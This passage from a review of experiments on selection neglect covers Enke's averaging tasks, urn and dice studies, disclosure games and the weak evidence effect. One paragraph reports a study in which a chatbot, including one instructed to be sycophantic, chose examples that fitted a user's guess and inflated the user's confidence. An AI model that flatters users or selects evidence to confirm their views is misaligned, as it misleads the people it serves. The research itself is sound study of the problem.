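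Averaging only the visible draws is a bigger mistake than treating them as randomly selected. A participant who thought that chance had picked her four draws would still know that the computer had drawn six, so she would estimate each missing draw at 100, the average of all the possible numbers. Her answer would be (480 + 200) / 6 = 113.33, which gives a neglect value of 0.6. Enke could not separate the two mistakes well in the main experiment because their predictions had a correlation of 0.99 across the eight tasks. He defined full neglect as answering with the visible average, based on a later test in which the program left out draws at random.

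### The same information without the gap

A participant who answers 110 may have neglected selection, but may also have added up wrongly or picked a round number. To account for such errors, Enke's matched control group saw everything the selected group saw, plus the missing draws in coarse form. Each missing draw below 100 appeared as a 70, and each one above 100 as a 130. In the first task they saw 130, 130, 150, 70, 70 and 70, and nothing distinguished the real 70 from the two that stood in for missing draws.

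Both groups had the same information, since participants in the selected group could work out that each missing draw was worth 70. The correct estimate, the payment and the temptation to round were also the same for both. Control participants even had more numbers to average. Poor arithmetic and confusion about the task should therefore affect both groups, and the difference between their estimates is due to the missing numbers.

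The control also removes errors that people make with any evidence, selected or not. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2023) showed 500 people evidence of 16 different strengths about which of two possibilities was true. When the evidence justified a belief below 0.60, people changed their beliefs too much, and they treated the weakest evidence as twice as strong as it was. When it justified a belief above about two thirds, they changed their beliefs too little. The estimated point where overreaction gave way to underreaction was 0.64.

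An error of this kind would distort a study of the persuader who shows an A from his ten balls. The face-value belief is 0.82 and the correct posterior is 0.60. On the curve that Augenblick and colleagues estimate, a typical person who ignored selection would report about 0.77, because people usually adjust too little to evidence that strong. A researcher without a control group would conclude that this person had made almost a quarter of the correction for selection. In a matched control, other participants could see a single, unselected ball of a color that makes up 60 percent of one urn and 40 percent of the other. That ball also justifies a belief of 0.60, so the reports it produces are a fair comparison for the reports people give after seeing the persuader's A.

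In Enke's control group, the mean answer was within two points of the correct estimate in every task. The selected group's mean always differed from the correct estimate in the direction of the visible average.

| Task | Correct estimate | Visible average | Mean answer, control | Mean answer, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 103.33 | 120 | 104.84 | 107.67 |
| 2 | 110 | 130 | 109.79 | 119.36 |
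| 3 | 96.67 | 80 | 96.58 | 90.88 |
| 4 | 90 | 100 | 90.21 | 94.00 |
| 5 | 100 | 115 | 98.79 | 107.78 |
| 6 | 110 | 100 | 110.29 | 108.08 |
| 7 | 120 | 130 | 118.29 | 122.04 |
| 8 | 90 | 100 | 89.16 | 95.89 |

Pooling the tasks, Enke estimated that neglect was 0.4 to 0.6 higher in the selected group than in the control group, depending on how he treated extreme answers. The groups were fairly small (74 and 38 people), but the difference was significant at the 1 percent level in every analysis. Neglect also lowered participants' expected earnings from the estimates, which were €6.33 in the selected group and €10.32 in the control group, so they seem to have had a reason to try.

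Another 75 people showed no less neglect after practicing on six similar tasks. After each pair of practice tasks, they saw their own estimates, the true averages and what they would have earned, and they then did the same eight tasks as everyone else. The feedback was informative enough to learn from. With two draws missing, chance typically moves the true average only about four points from the correct estimate, whereas the visible average was wrong by 10 to 20 points in the eight main tasks. In an earlier version of the study, participants saw the estimates of two other people who had received the same evidence, and most kept their own answer even when the others disagreed.

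### An average that describes almost nobody

The average neglect value in the selected group was 0.49. This might mean that a typical participant makes half of the necessary correction, or that half of the participants make all of it and the other half make none. In the first task, the second possibility would mean that half of the participants answered 103.33 and half answered 120, so the average would be 111.67 even though nobody gave that answer.

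The difference affects what advice would help. If everyone made half of the correction, advice to lower the estimate by another eight points would bring the whole group close to the truth. If there were two groups, the same advice would move the people who were already correct down to 95 and the rest only to 112.

To tell these cases apart, Enke found the neglect value, in steps of 0.1, that matched the most answers out of each participant's eight. He did this for 224 people who had faced selected draws, including those who received feedback and those who did the tasks one at a time. The best match was 0 or 1 for 60 percent of them, compared with 0 for 80 percent of the control group.

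Only 53 percent of participants met Enke's standard for a stable type, which was at least three answers that agreed with their best-fitting neglect value. Of these people, 87 percent were at exactly 0 (full correction) or exactly 1 (no correction), and very few consistently made a partial correction. The other 47 percent had an average neglect of 0.35, so their answers were not simply scattered around the correct estimate.

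Rounding probably makes the two clusters look sharper than they are. In tasks 4, 6, 7 and 8, the correct estimate and the visible average are neighboring multiples of ten. Participants answered in multiples of ten 69 percent of the time, and in these tasks such an answer always produces a whole-number score, even if the participant's belief lies halfway between the two benchmarks. Three matching answers out of eight is also a lenient standard for assigning a type. A participant who assumed every missing draw was 100 would seem to have no stable type, because she would score 0.6 in the first task, 0.5 in the second and 1 in the fourth. The evidence for two groups is good, but the share of people in each is uncertain.

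Laziness does not explain who ended up in which group. People with better school grades showed slightly less neglect, as did those who took longer. But even if taking longer caused the reduction, moving someone from full neglect to the correct estimate would take about four extra minutes per task, and participants spent only 48 seconds on average.

### Forgetting the missing draws or failing to correct for them

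A participant who goes wrong may never have thought about the missing draws, even though she answered questions about them a few minutes earlier, or she may have thought about them and not known how to account for them. Enke ran several further versions of the experiment in which these two explanations predict different results.

One version still hid some of the draws but removed the need to reason about selection. Participants estimated the average of eight draws after seeing four picked at random, so each missing draw had an expected value of 100. If the visible draws averaged 120, the correct estimate was 110. The distribution of neglect values was statistically indistinguishable from the original one, again with clusters at 0 and 1, although the neglect should have disappeared if reasoning about selection had been the difficulty. This version also justifies treating an estimate equal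 to the visible average as full neglect. Participants who remembered the missing draws and put each at 100 would have been correct, so those at 1 had apparently not considered them at all.

This result means that the neglect parameter in the main experiment partly measures a failure to allow for missing data of any kind, whether or not someone selected what remained. The matched control cannot separate this failure from selection neglect, because it fills in the missing draws and removes the selection problem at the same time. To measure selection neglect specifically, a study also needs a group from which draws are withheld at random.

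Enke next made the arithmetic easier while leaving the correction unchanged. In the harder version, half of the possible draws were 70 and the rest were 104, 114, 128, 136, 148 and 150. In the easier version, half were 70 and half were 130. After a guess of "above", every missing draw had to be a 70 in both versions. One group might see 150, 104, 148 and 114 while the other saw 130 four times, and both had to account for two missing 70s. Neglect was 0.2 to 0.3 lower in the easier version, where the median participant showed none and the average was 0.13.

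Using two draws instead of six, with the harder set of numbers, reduced neglect by about the same amount, again to a median of zero. Enke concludes that the computation distracts people from what is missing, because the correction was equally hard in every version. The two-draw comparison is weaker evidence for this, because participants often saw one number when they knew there were two, and that gap is hard to overlook even with little attention to spare.

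In the most direct test, Enke added a hint to the instructions and to the screen where participants typed their estimates, reminding them to also pay attention to the draws that the program did not show. The hint gave them no new information, since everyone had already passed the control questions. Average neglect fell from 0.50 to 0.30, and the median fell from 0.50 to 0.10. Depending on the analysis, the reduction was 0.2 to 0.4, or about half of the original difference between the selected and control groups.

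Most participants evidently had the knowledge they needed. When Enke asked them for the average of ten draws that were all above 100, and of ten that were all below it, almost 80 percent gave the right answer. Yet neglect persisted even with a reminder in front of them, so some probably did not see how to use what they knew. The experiment also made the correction much easier than it usually is, because participants could replace each missing draw with an average such as 70. A newspaper reader who remembers that editors leave stories out has no comparable value to fill in.

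### When people know the rule and when they have to guess it

In a Spanish experiment, participants who knew how the evidence was selected showed no selection neglect on average. López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas (2022), in *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect*, gave each student an urn of 100 red and blue balls, which was equally likely to contain 10, 40 or 60 red ones. In each of ten rounds, a computer drew five balls, putting each one back. It showed the student every red ball drawn, but each blue one only 10 percent of the time. The student then guessed the number of red balls in the urn and earned €10 if the guess from one randomly chosen round was right.

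This rule makes every urn look mostly red. In the long run, 53 percent of the visible balls are red if the urn has 10 red balls, 87 percent if it has 40, and 94 percent if it has 60. But a student who knows the rule loses no information, because every missing ball must be blue. She can estimate the urn's share of red balls by dividing the number of red balls she sees by the total number of draws.

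Each of the three groups had 62 students. One group knew the full rule, another knew only that some of the five draws would stay hidden, and the last knew neither the rule nor that any draws were hidden.

| | Knew the rule | Knew that some draws were hidden | Knew neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses of 60 red balls | 31.3% | 53.1% | 56.6% |
| Average guess, all rounds | 38.2 | 46.0 | 48.0 |
| Average guess, last round | 36.6 | 51.0 | 49.8 |
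| Students who won the €10 | 54.8% | 46.8% | 38.7% |

The fully informed group was right on average, since a third of the urns should have 60 red balls and the average urn should have 36.7. Individual guesses were less accurate. Only 57 percent were the best guess given the draws, and about 16 percent fitted the visible balls better than the full set of draws.

Students who were warned that some draws were hidden guessed 60 about as often as those who knew nothing about the hidden draws, and they were just as confident. Confidence rose over the rounds in all three groups, although the draws they saw looked less and less like a random sample. After ten rounds, a student whose urn had 40 red balls could expect to have seen about 20 red balls and 3 blue ones. Even from an urn with 60 red balls, a random sample of 23 would contain 20 or more red ones only about once in 200 tries.

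These students are harder to judge than Enke's participants, because without the rule there is no single correct posterior. A student who has no reason to suspect a filter may sensibly assume there is none. López-Pérez and colleagues also show that even a perfect reasoner who starts out unsure whether balls are missing can become convinced that none are, if she overestimates how many red balls the urn holds. Rounds in which she sees one ball or none fit that belief well. The warned students have less excuse, since they knew the computer drew five balls every round and could count how many it had shown.

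These results differ sharply from those in Bonn, even though Enke's participants also knew the rule. López-Pérez and colleagues suggest that their task was easier because participants had to keep track of two colors rather than average six numbers. Enke's results support this explanation, because his median participant also made the full correction when there were two possible numbers. The form of the answer may also have contributed. A student choosing among 10, 40 and 60 can neglect selection a little and still make the same choice, but the same neglect would show up in an average estimated to two decimal places.

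### Investors who see only the projects that went ahead

Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2023), in *Everyday econometricians*, studied a case in which the selection results from other people's decisions. Someone thinking of opening a restaurant can look at existing restaurants, but not at those that sensible people decided against opening. In the experiment, a project succeeded if three ten-sided dice added up to at least 22. An investor saw one of the dice and decided whether to pay €1 for a project that returned €3.40 if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. If the visible die shows s, the chance of success is (s² − s)/200, which is 28 percent for an 8 and 36 percent for a 9. Investing is profitable on average only if the chance is above 29 percent, so a risk-neutral investor should invest on a 9 or a 10, which happens 20 percent of the time.

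Investors also saw a record of projects that others had carried out, sorted by the number on the die that the investor could see. The others had seen a different die and had mostly invested when it was high, so a project with a 7 on the investor's die entered the record mainly when that other die was high. By the last round, the recorded success rate for a 7 was 41 percent, though the true chance was 21 percent. An investor who trusted the recorded rate would invest in a project that loses money on average.

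The first experiment had 192 participants in four groups of 48. All of them knew how the dice determined success, so they could have ignored the record. Participants who saw only the projects that went ahead invested 36 percent of the time over the last five rounds. The control group, whose record also included the projects that others had turned down, invested 28 percent of the time, so the selected record accounts for eight percentage points. A risk-neutral investor should invest 20 percent of the time, and comparing participants with that benchmark alone would have overstated their neglect.

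In another group, Barron and colleagues replaced one of every three investors with a computer that saw all the dice and backed only successful projects. The recorded success rate for a 7 rose to 60 percent, and the remaining people invested 42 percent of the time. One investor's better decisions thus made the others' decisions worse. In the last group, everyone looked at the same die. The record for a 9 included every backed project with a 9, whatever the other dice showed, and its success rate was about right. These participants invested 29 percent of the time, about as often as the control group.

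A second experiment, with 1,000 people online, separated what participants believed from how much they liked to gamble. Each participant made the investment decision once, in most versions of the experiment with the record in view. Participants also chose whether to take lotteries with the same payoffs as the investment and stated chances of winning. One set of lotteries used the correct chances, and another used the success rates in the record. The lottery choices show what each participant would do if they held the correct beliefs and if they trusted the record, so each participant in effect serves as their own matched control.

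Barron and colleagues score people from 1 for correct beliefs to 0 for trusting the record, so subtracting their score from 1 puts it on Enke's scale, where 1 is complete neglect. Average neglect in the main version was 1.09. Of the 202 participants, 47 percent invested exactly as often as they did when the stated chances came from the record, and another 25 percent invested more often. Another 3 percent invested exactly as often as they did when given the correct chances. In Enke's Bonn experiment, about a third of participants were close to the correct estimate.

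Some of this excess would have occurred without any record. In a version with no past data, 78 percent of people invested more than they did in the lotteries with the correct chances, compared with 82 percent when they saw the record. One likely reason is that people who cannot work out a probability guess too close to 50 percent, and every true chance here was lower than that. Barron and colleagues therefore lowered the number needed for success from 22 to 17, so that many of the true chances were above 50 percent. After this change, 42 percent invested too much without the record and 82 percent with it, which is much better evidence that the record misled people.

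Simplifying the problem helped, as it had in Bonn. With two dice instead of three, average neglect fell to 0.73. But leading questions meant to get participants to notice what was missing left it at 1.11, and a table showing how many projects others had carried out left it at 1.02. By contrast, Enke's reminder had cut neglect by about half.

The most likely explanation for the difference is that investors have a harder correction to make once they notice that information is missing. Enke's participants only had to add one or two 70s, while an investor has to work out probabilities for three dice or estimate how much the other investors' choices inflated the record. Even without an exact answer, an investor who saw that the record favored successful projects could have improved on it by investing less than its success rates implied, but most participants did not.

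### From draws and dice to reviews and chatbots

All of these tasks are abstract, the sums at stake are small, and nobody has years of experience with them, so people might do better with decisions that matter to them. Augenblick and colleagues checked whether the updating errors they had found in the laboratory also occur in real markets, using more than five million transactions on a sports betting market and over four million daily prices of stock index options. In both markets, as in the experiment, beliefs moved too much when news was likely to be weak and too little when it was likely to be strong. This shows that one error of judgment can persist among experienced traders when the stakes are high, but the study did not measure selection neglect.

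For evidence on selection itself, López-Pérez and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Jonathan Koehler and Molly Mercer that used realistic mutual fund advertisements. Fund companies advertise their best performers, but both novices and professional investors responded as if the companies had not picked which funds to show.

Laboratory experiments may also overstate how well people discount selected information. Enke's participants knew the selection rule, knew how many draws were missing and had just answered questions about both, whereas someone reading product reviews knows none of this exactly. When Barron and colleagues withheld the explanation of how the dice determined success, participants who saw the selected record invested even more than those who had been given the explanation. The size of the effect is also unlikely to carry over from one setting to another, so a neglect value of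 0.5 describes only the task and group in which it was measured. Neglect ranged from none on average in the Spanish urns to complete with three dice, and within Enke's experiment it changed with the set of numbers.

The chatbot that Batista and Griffiths tested resembles Enke's program because it chose number sequences to fit the guess a participant had just typed. An unmodified commercial chatbot raised people's confidence about as much as one instructed to be sycophantic. But participants did not know how the chatbot chose its examples, so they were in the same position as the Spanish students who knew neither the rule nor that anything was missing. The study therefore has no correct posterior from which to calculate a neglect parameter.

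A matched control for an AI assistant can be simple. Suppose an assistant quotes three favorable reviews of a vacuum cleaner, and users know that it searched all fifty reviews for favorable ones and picked three of those at random. All they can infer about the total is that at least three of the fifty are favorable. A researcher could show a control group the same three quotations, tell them only that at least three of the fifty reviews are favorable, and ask both groups how many are.

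## Selection by a sender with a motive

In Enke's experiment, a computer selected the evidence by a rule that every participant had studied. In other settings, the person selecting the evidence often gains from what others conclude and seldom explains the rule, so others have to infer it from that person's motive. Economists study this problem in games where a sender cannot fake evidence but can withhold some of it from a receiver.

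A sender with a motive can leave out unfavorable evidence in two ways, by concealing it or by selecting what to show. A restaurant conceals evidence when it doesn't post its hygiene grade on the door, but a customer who knows that every restaurant has a grade can see that one is missing. A manufacturer selects evidence when it has fifty reviews and room for three in its advertisement, and prints the three most favorable. Readers can't detect this from the number of reviews printed, because even an honest manufacturer could print only three.

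Inferring the sender's selection rule from his motive is circular. His gain from showing a piece of evidence depends on what the receiver will conclude from it, which depends on the rule she thinks he is following. Game theorists look for an equilibrium, in which the sender's rule is his best choice given the receiver's beliefs, and her beliefs are correct given his rule. With the red and yellow urns, one equilibrium is for the sender to show his most favorable balls and for the receiver to apply Bayes' rule on the assumption that he does.

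There are other equilibria too. If receivers took a ball of any color as a sign of a yellow urn, senders would show nothing, and receivers would never discover their mistake. Farina and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that more favorable evidence always leads to a higher belief in red. This held in 90 percent of comparisons in their data, so the assumption is reasonable, but a receiver who knows only the sender's motive has to make it herself.

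### Silence as bad news

Suppose a firm knows the quality of its product, a whole number from 1 to 5, and can either prove it or say nothing. All five numbers are equally likely. If every firm said nothing, buyers would expect a 3, so firms with a 4 or a 5 would gain by proving it. The silent firms would then be those with a 1, 2 or 3, whose average is 2, so firms with a 3 would also gain by proving it. That would leave an average of 1.5, so firms with a 2 would prove it too. Only firms with a 1 have no reason to prove their quality, so buyers should assume that any silent firm has a 1. Economists call this argument unraveling.

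For unraveling to occur, the firm must be able to prove its quality at little or no cost and be unable to lie. Buyers must know that the firm has the information and wants to look good. They must also follow the reasoning to the end, and firms must expect them to. *Hiding a Flaw?* (Farina and Leccese, 2025) cites models in which unraveling fails because disclosure is costly or because receivers are unsure whether the sender has anything to disclose. For example, an applicant who never took a test looks the same as one who is hiding a bad score.

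Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, built a game that met all of unraveling's premises about costs, proof and knowledge, so only people's reasoning could make it fail. In each of 45 rounds, 324 participants formed random pairs. The sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and either reported it truthfully or sent nothing. The receiver then guessed the number, in steps of one half. Senders earned more when the guess was higher, and receivers earned more when it was closer to the truth. Everyone knew that a blank message meant the sender had chosen not to report.

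Senders reported about 95 percent of 4s and 5s and more than 80 percent of 3s, but only 44.5 percent of 2s and 11 percent of 1s. Under unraveling, they would have reported every 2. But hiding a 2 benefited senders because receivers guessed too high when they saw no report.

| | No feedback, fixed roles | No feedback, changing roles | Feedback, changing roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average hidden number, all rounds | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
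| Average guess after silence, all rounds | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |
| Average hidden number, last 15 rounds | 1.59 | 1.67 | 1.46 |
| Average guess after silence, last 15 rounds | 2.18 | 2.09 | 1.50 |

Participants in the feedback group learned the secret number after every round, and by the last 15 rounds they had almost stopped overestimating. General statistics did not have this effect. After round 45, participants whose roles changed saw how often senders had reported each number, then played five more rounds. Among those who had received no earlier feedback, the average guess after silence went from 2.13 to 2.17. Higher stakes did not help either. Receivers with fixed roles lost about 10 percent of what they could have earned, and about the same share in an extra task that paid ten times as much.

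Receivers seem to have guessed wrong because they misjudged senders. With fixed roles, they estimated that senders had reported 27 percent of 2s, when the true figure was 42 percent. They therefore overestimated the chance that a silent sender was hiding a 2. Their guesses tended to match their stated beliefs about senders, which suggests that they thought about the selection rule but got it wrong. However, Jin and colleagues asked about those beliefs only after the last round, when people may have picked answers that justified their earlier guesses. Senders understood receivers much better, estimating the average guess after silence at 2.27 when it was 2.24.

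Farina and Leccese tried to make the missing information more noticeable by giving the sender two numbers, each of which he could report or hide, so that a receiver might see a reported number next to a blank. Senders expected receivers to become more suspicious, and they reported 33.4 percent of 1s and 2s, up from 16.5 percent with a single number. But receivers did not. In both versions, their guesses for hidden numbers stayed close to 3, as if they thought a number's being hidden was unrelated to its value.

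### One ball out of one, ten or fifty

The experiment by Farina and colleagues covers both concealment and selection in one game. The 414 participants, students at Columbia University and New York University, kept the same role for 30 rounds and played each round with a random partner. The sender saw the urn's color and N balls drawn from it, and could show the receiver up to K of them. The receiver then stated the probability that the urn was red and was paid under the binarized scoring rule. The sender's earnings rose in proportion to that stated probability. After every round, both players saw the urn's color and all N balls.

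Six groups played with different numbers of balls. The sender could show one ball out of 1, 10 or 50, or three balls out of 3, 10 or 50. If he can show every ball he has, he can mislead only by concealing. If he has more balls than he can show, he can also select which ones to show. The results below come from the last 15 rounds, when participants had had time to learn.

Senders switched from concealing to selecting once they had more balls to choose from. When they were free to show everything, they held back about a third of their balls. When they had 10 or 50 balls, they sent an empty message only 17 times out of 2,070, because they nearly always had something good to show. Farina and colleagues point out that a law requiring senders to fill their message would therefore change very little in these groups.

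Receivers became more skeptical as senders had more balls to choose from. After a single A, their average belief in red was 0.82 when the sender had one ball and 0.64 when he had fifty. If they had ignored selection completely, it would have stayed at 0.82. Farina and colleagues tested whether receivers adjusted enough by comparing equally favorable messages, scored on a scale from 4 for an A to 1 for a D or an empty place. When the sender could show one ball, receivers lowered their beliefs by 17 percentage points as the pool grew from one ball to fifty, but should have lowered them by 26. When he could show three, they lowered their beliefs by 28 points as the pool grew from three balls to fifty, but should have lowered them by 43. Receivers came closest when the sender could show three balls out of ten, making about four fifths of the necessary reduction.

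The remaining error is measured by the response gap, which is a receiver's stated belief minus the best belief given how senders actually behaved. For each message, Farina and colleagues took the best belief to be the share of senders of that message who had a red urn. A positive gap means the receiver was too confident in red.

| Balls the sender could show | Balls he had | Gap, all messages | Gap, full messages | Gap, empty messages |
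|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6.6 | 5.0 | 9.9 |
| 1 | 10 | 11.7 | 11.6 | too few |
| 1 | 50 | 10.0 | 10.1 | too few |
| 3 | 3 | 5.2 | −3.3 | 14.6 |
| 3 | 10 | 5.3 | 4.7 | too few |
| 3 | 50 | 12.1 | 11.3 | too few |

Averaged over all messages in a group, the best belief equals the share of urns that were red, which is about one half. A gap of 10 points across all messages therefore means that receivers put the chance of red at about 60 percent on average. The pull toward 50 percent that Danz and colleagues found under this payment rule cannot explain the excess, because moving every belief the same fraction of the way toward 50 percent would leave an average of 50 percent unchanged. The pull could still distort the gap for a particular message.

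Some of the optimism is unrelated to selection, since there was a gap of 5 points even when the sender showed the only ball he had. But for equally favorable messages, the gap was 6 to 15 points larger when the sender had more balls to choose from. Receivers evidently adjusted for selection in the right direction, but not by enough.

Receivers did about as badly with silence as with selected evidence, and the difference was statistically significant in only one comparison. Selection did more damage overall because senders with large pools used it in nearly every message. Farina and colleagues show that both errors could arise if a fixed share of receivers take messages at face value and learn nothing from silence, while the rest reason correctly. This assumption roughly reproduces the pattern of gaps in the table. Enke's participants also tended to fall into two such groups, but Farina and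 colleagues' evidence for the groups is only that the averages fit.

### Which senders the benchmark assumes

The response gap measures receivers against a benchmark based on how the senders they met actually behaved. A researcher could instead use equilibrium play as the benchmark, which assumes that every sender shows his most favorable balls. The two benchmarks would agree if every sender did this, but a minority did not.

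When senders could show three balls out of fifty, 71 percent played much as predicted. Another 17 percent showed their best balls when the urn was red but often showed their worst when it was yellow. Farina and colleagues call these senders deception averse. Every ball was real, so they could not have lied, but they avoided showing true evidence that would mislead. This lowered their earnings to about 51 points a round, compared with 65 for those who played as predicted.

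Scrupulous senders make favorable evidence more trustworthy. Suppose that one sender in six never shows an A from a yellow urn, while the others always show an A if they have one. With fifty balls, an A then appears from practically every red urn but from only about 83 percent of yellow ones, so

P(red | A) = 1 / (1 + 0.83) = 0.55

The regression that Farina and colleagues fitted to their data also implies that the best belief after an A is about 0.55 when the sender shows one ball of fifty. It would be 0.50 if senders played the equilibrium strategy. The receivers' average belief was 0.64, which is 14 percentage points too high by the equilibrium benchmark but only 9 points too high given the senders they faced. On Enke's scale, where 1 is complete neglect, the neglect parameter is 0.44 by the first comparison and 0.33 by the second. A receiver who had learned exactly how these senders behaved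 and answered 0.55 would score 0.16 by the equilibrium benchmark, which would wrongly suggest that she slightly neglected selection.

The wrong benchmark can even make a failure look like a success. Farina and colleagues measure how much information gets through by the correlation between the urn's color and the receiver's belief. When senders showed one ball out of fifty, receivers achieved a correlation of 0.23, far above the 0.06 that equilibrium play would allow. But a perfect reasoner could have reached 0.38 from the messages senders actually sent, so receivers missed a good deal of the available information.

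In the secret-number game, senders departed from equilibrium for a different reason. They hid more than the theory predicts because receivers guessed too high when senders stayed silent. In the group with fixed roles, the average guess after silence was 2.24, which is 1.24 above the equilibrium guess of 1. But the numbers senders were hiding averaged 1.73, so receivers overestimated them by only 0.51. Given what senders in that group hid, guessing 1 every time would have earned about 92 points per silent message, compared with 95 for guessing 1.5.

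To judge whether people interpret evidence well, a researcher should therefore use the senders' actual behavior as the benchmark. But this benchmark is unreliable for messages that senders rarely use, and it assumes that receivers know senders' habits, which they may not. Someone who meets a sender once, without feedback, cannot know that one in six is scrupulous. Her response gap could reflect either a reasonable but mistaken guess about other people's honesty or a failure to allow for selection.

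### Weak support that counts against a claim

Partial discounting is most dangerous when the evidence is only mildly favorable, like a B that a persuader shows as the best of his ten balls. After that B, the correct posterior for red is less than 1 percent, compared with 56 percent if the B is taken at face value. This assumes that the persuader never slips. If he shows a ball at random one time in ten, a B appears with probability 0.027 from a red urn and 0.308 from a yellow one, and the chance of red after a B is 8 percent. These rare slips raise the posterior tenfold because most Bs from red urns are now mistakes, but a B is still strong evidence for yellow. Farina and colleagues' receivers had more trouble with less favorable messages in general. For each step down the scale from A to D, their response gap grew by about 4 points when the sender could show one ball and by about 6 when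 he could show three.

People can treat weak evidence for a claim as evidence against it, which psychologists call the weak evidence effect. If a prosecutor's whole case is one witness with circumstantial evidence, a juror may think the defendant is more likely to be innocent than before. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, argue that this reaction makes sense if the juror expects prosecutors to present their strongest evidence, and that it should disappear if the juror doesn't expect this.

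They tested this with a game called the Stick Contest. A judge has to decide whether the average length of five hidden sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, is more or less than 5 inches. Two contestants can see all five sticks, and each reveals one. One contestant wins if the judge says the average is more than 5 inches, and the other wins if she says it is less. The 723 online participants first looked at a set of sticks measuring 2, 4, 7, 8 and 9 inches and said which one each contestant would show. They then acted as the judge for a different set and gave their belief on a slider after seeing one stick.

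The crucial cases involve weak evidence, where a contestant showed a stick that barely supported their side, such as a 6-inch stick from the one arguing for longer. Two thirds of participants had expected contestants to show their strongest stick. After weak evidence, this group's average belief in the contestant's side was 34.7 on a scale from 0 to 100, below the neutral point of 50. Participants who had expected some other stick averaged 50.1, so weak evidence left their belief almost unchanged on average.

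The people who expected strategic selection reversed the direction of the evidence, but probably not by enough. Suppose that each stick is equally likely to be any whole number of inches from 1 to 9 and that the contestant always reveals his longest. If that stick is 6 inches long, the chance that all five average more than 5 inches is only about 3 percent. Participants did not know the distribution of lengths this exactly, and Barnett and colleagues paid them a flat fee for answers on a slider, so 34.7 is not a precise measure of neglect. It does fit the pattern in the urn experiment, in which people adjusted in the right direction but not far enough.

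The link between expectations and beliefs is a correlation, because Barnett and colleagues did not assign participants to expect strong or weak evidence. Participants who named a weaker stick may have been less attentive in both parts of the study. But the researchers dropped people who failed attention checks, and some of the remaining participants gave sensible reasons for expecting a contestant to hold back his best stick. A stronger test would train one group on contestants who always show their strongest evidence and another on contestants who do not.

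### Human and computer persuaders

Receivers who discount too little may misjudge the sender's strategy, or they may know it and fail to work out what it implies. *Persuasion Bias in Science* (Degan, Li and Xie, 2019) separated these explanations by replacing some persuaders with a computer that followed a fixed strategy, so receivers did not have to guess how a person would choose.

Their game has two bins of 50 balls. All the balls in a bin are the same color, red or blue with equal probability, and a project is worth one point for each red ball in the two bins. The persuader, who always wants the project to go ahead, picks one bin to reveal. An evaluator then either implements the project or keeps a sure payment of 10, 40 or 70 points. In the first part of the experiment, the persuader chooses blindly. In the second, he privately learns the color of one bin before choosing. He should reveal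 that bin if it is red and otherwise reveal the other one, which may be red.

An evaluator who understands this strategy can work out what each color means. A persuader who follows it reveals a blue bin only if both bins are blue, in which case the project is worth nothing. He reveals a red bin in the other three cases, in which the project is worth 100, 50 and 50 points, an average of 67. After a blind choice, the project is worth an average of 25 points if the revealed bin is blue and 75 if it is red. Two situations therefore distinguish people who allow for selection from people who ignore it. When the sure payment is 10 and the revealed bin is blue, an evaluator should implement the project if the choice was blind and refuse if the persuader had information. The same is true when the sure payment is 70 and the revealed bin is red.

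| Share of decisions to implement | Human persuader | Computer persuader |
|---|---|---|
| Blue bin, sure payment of 10, blind choice | 60% | 88% |
| Blue bin, sure payment of 10, informed choice | 43% | 37% |
| Red bin, sure payment of 70, blind choice | 51% | 65% |
| Red bin, sure payment of 70, informed choice | 46% | 46% |

When the persuader gained information, evaluators responded more strongly if they faced a computer than if they faced a person. In both situations, the drop was statistically significant with the computer but not with people. Degan and colleagues suggest that uncertainty about a human persuader's strategy may explain part of this difference.

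The table gives only weak support for that idea. Evaluators' final results were nearly the same with both kinds of persuader, and the two groups did not differ significantly once the persuader had information. They differed mainly in the first part, when the persuader knew nothing and there was no strategy to infer. With only 18 evaluators in each group, that early difference may have been due to chance, and the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit from knowing the rule.

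The choice of benchmark also affects this comparison. Human persuaders followed the profitable strategy 84 percent of the time, so they sometimes revealed a blue bin when the other was red. At that rate, a project behind a blue bin was worth about 12 points on average, slightly more than the sure payment of 10. The evaluators who implemented it 43 percent of the time were wrong by the equilibrium benchmark, but implementing it was a reasonable gamble given how persuaders behaved.

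The computer, by contrast, never departed from its strategy, so a blue bin guaranteed that the project was worthless. Evaluators still gave up 10 points for it in 37 percent of these decisions. Accepting after a red bin is a much smaller mistake, since it exchanges 70 points for an average of 67. In the published version of the study, *An experimental investigation of persuasion through selective disclosure of evidence*, Degan, Li and Xie (2023) conclude that decision-makers do not adequately take the persuader's manipulation into account. The decisions to accept worthless projects suggest that guessing what a persuader will do is only part of the difficulty, because some people who had no need to guess the rule still failed to use it, as in Enke's experiment.

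## What people assume about how examples were chosen

Cognitive psychologists use a different design to test whether people allow for selection, and their results look more encouraging. They show two groups the same examples, give each group a different account of how someone chose them, and compare how readily the groups generalize a word or a property from the examples to new cases. Because the examples are identical, only the account can explain a difference between the groups.

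### Weak, strong and helpful sampling

Under weak sampling, someone picks items without regard to whether they have a property, then finds out whether they do. Under strong sampling, someone draws at random from the items that have it. Under helpful sampling, which psychologists also call pedagogical, someone who knows the truth picks the items that best convey it, as the teacher with the urn did. Knowing that examples were chosen at random isn't enough to distinguish weak from strong sampling, because the draw could have been from all the items or only from those with the property.

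Hayes, Navarro and colleagues (2019), in *The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions*, give the example of a learner who hears that dogs and wolves produce a substance called leptine and wonders which animals produce it. She starts with six equally likely answers: canines (36 species), bears (8), placental mammals (4,000), kangaroos and their relatives (59), marsupials (334) and all mammals (5,000). Only canines, placental mammals and all mammals include both dogs and wolves.

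If someone picked two animals without regard to leptine and both turned out to produce it, the three remaining answers predicted that result equally well, and each now has a probability of 1/3. If someone drew the two names from a list of leptine producers, the length of the list matters:

P(dog, wolf | canines) = 1/36 × 1/35 = 0.00079

P(dog, wolf | all mammals) = 1/5,000 × 1/4,999 = 0.00000004

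The first probability is almost 20,000 times the second, and the correct posterior for canines is above 0.999. A helpful teacher who wanted to convey "all mammals" would have named a dog and a koala, so if she named a dog and a wolf, that would be even stronger evidence against "all mammals". If the learner had heard about dogs and koalas, only "all mammals" would have fitted, and the explanation of how the examples were chosen would have made no difference.

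### Three examples of a new word

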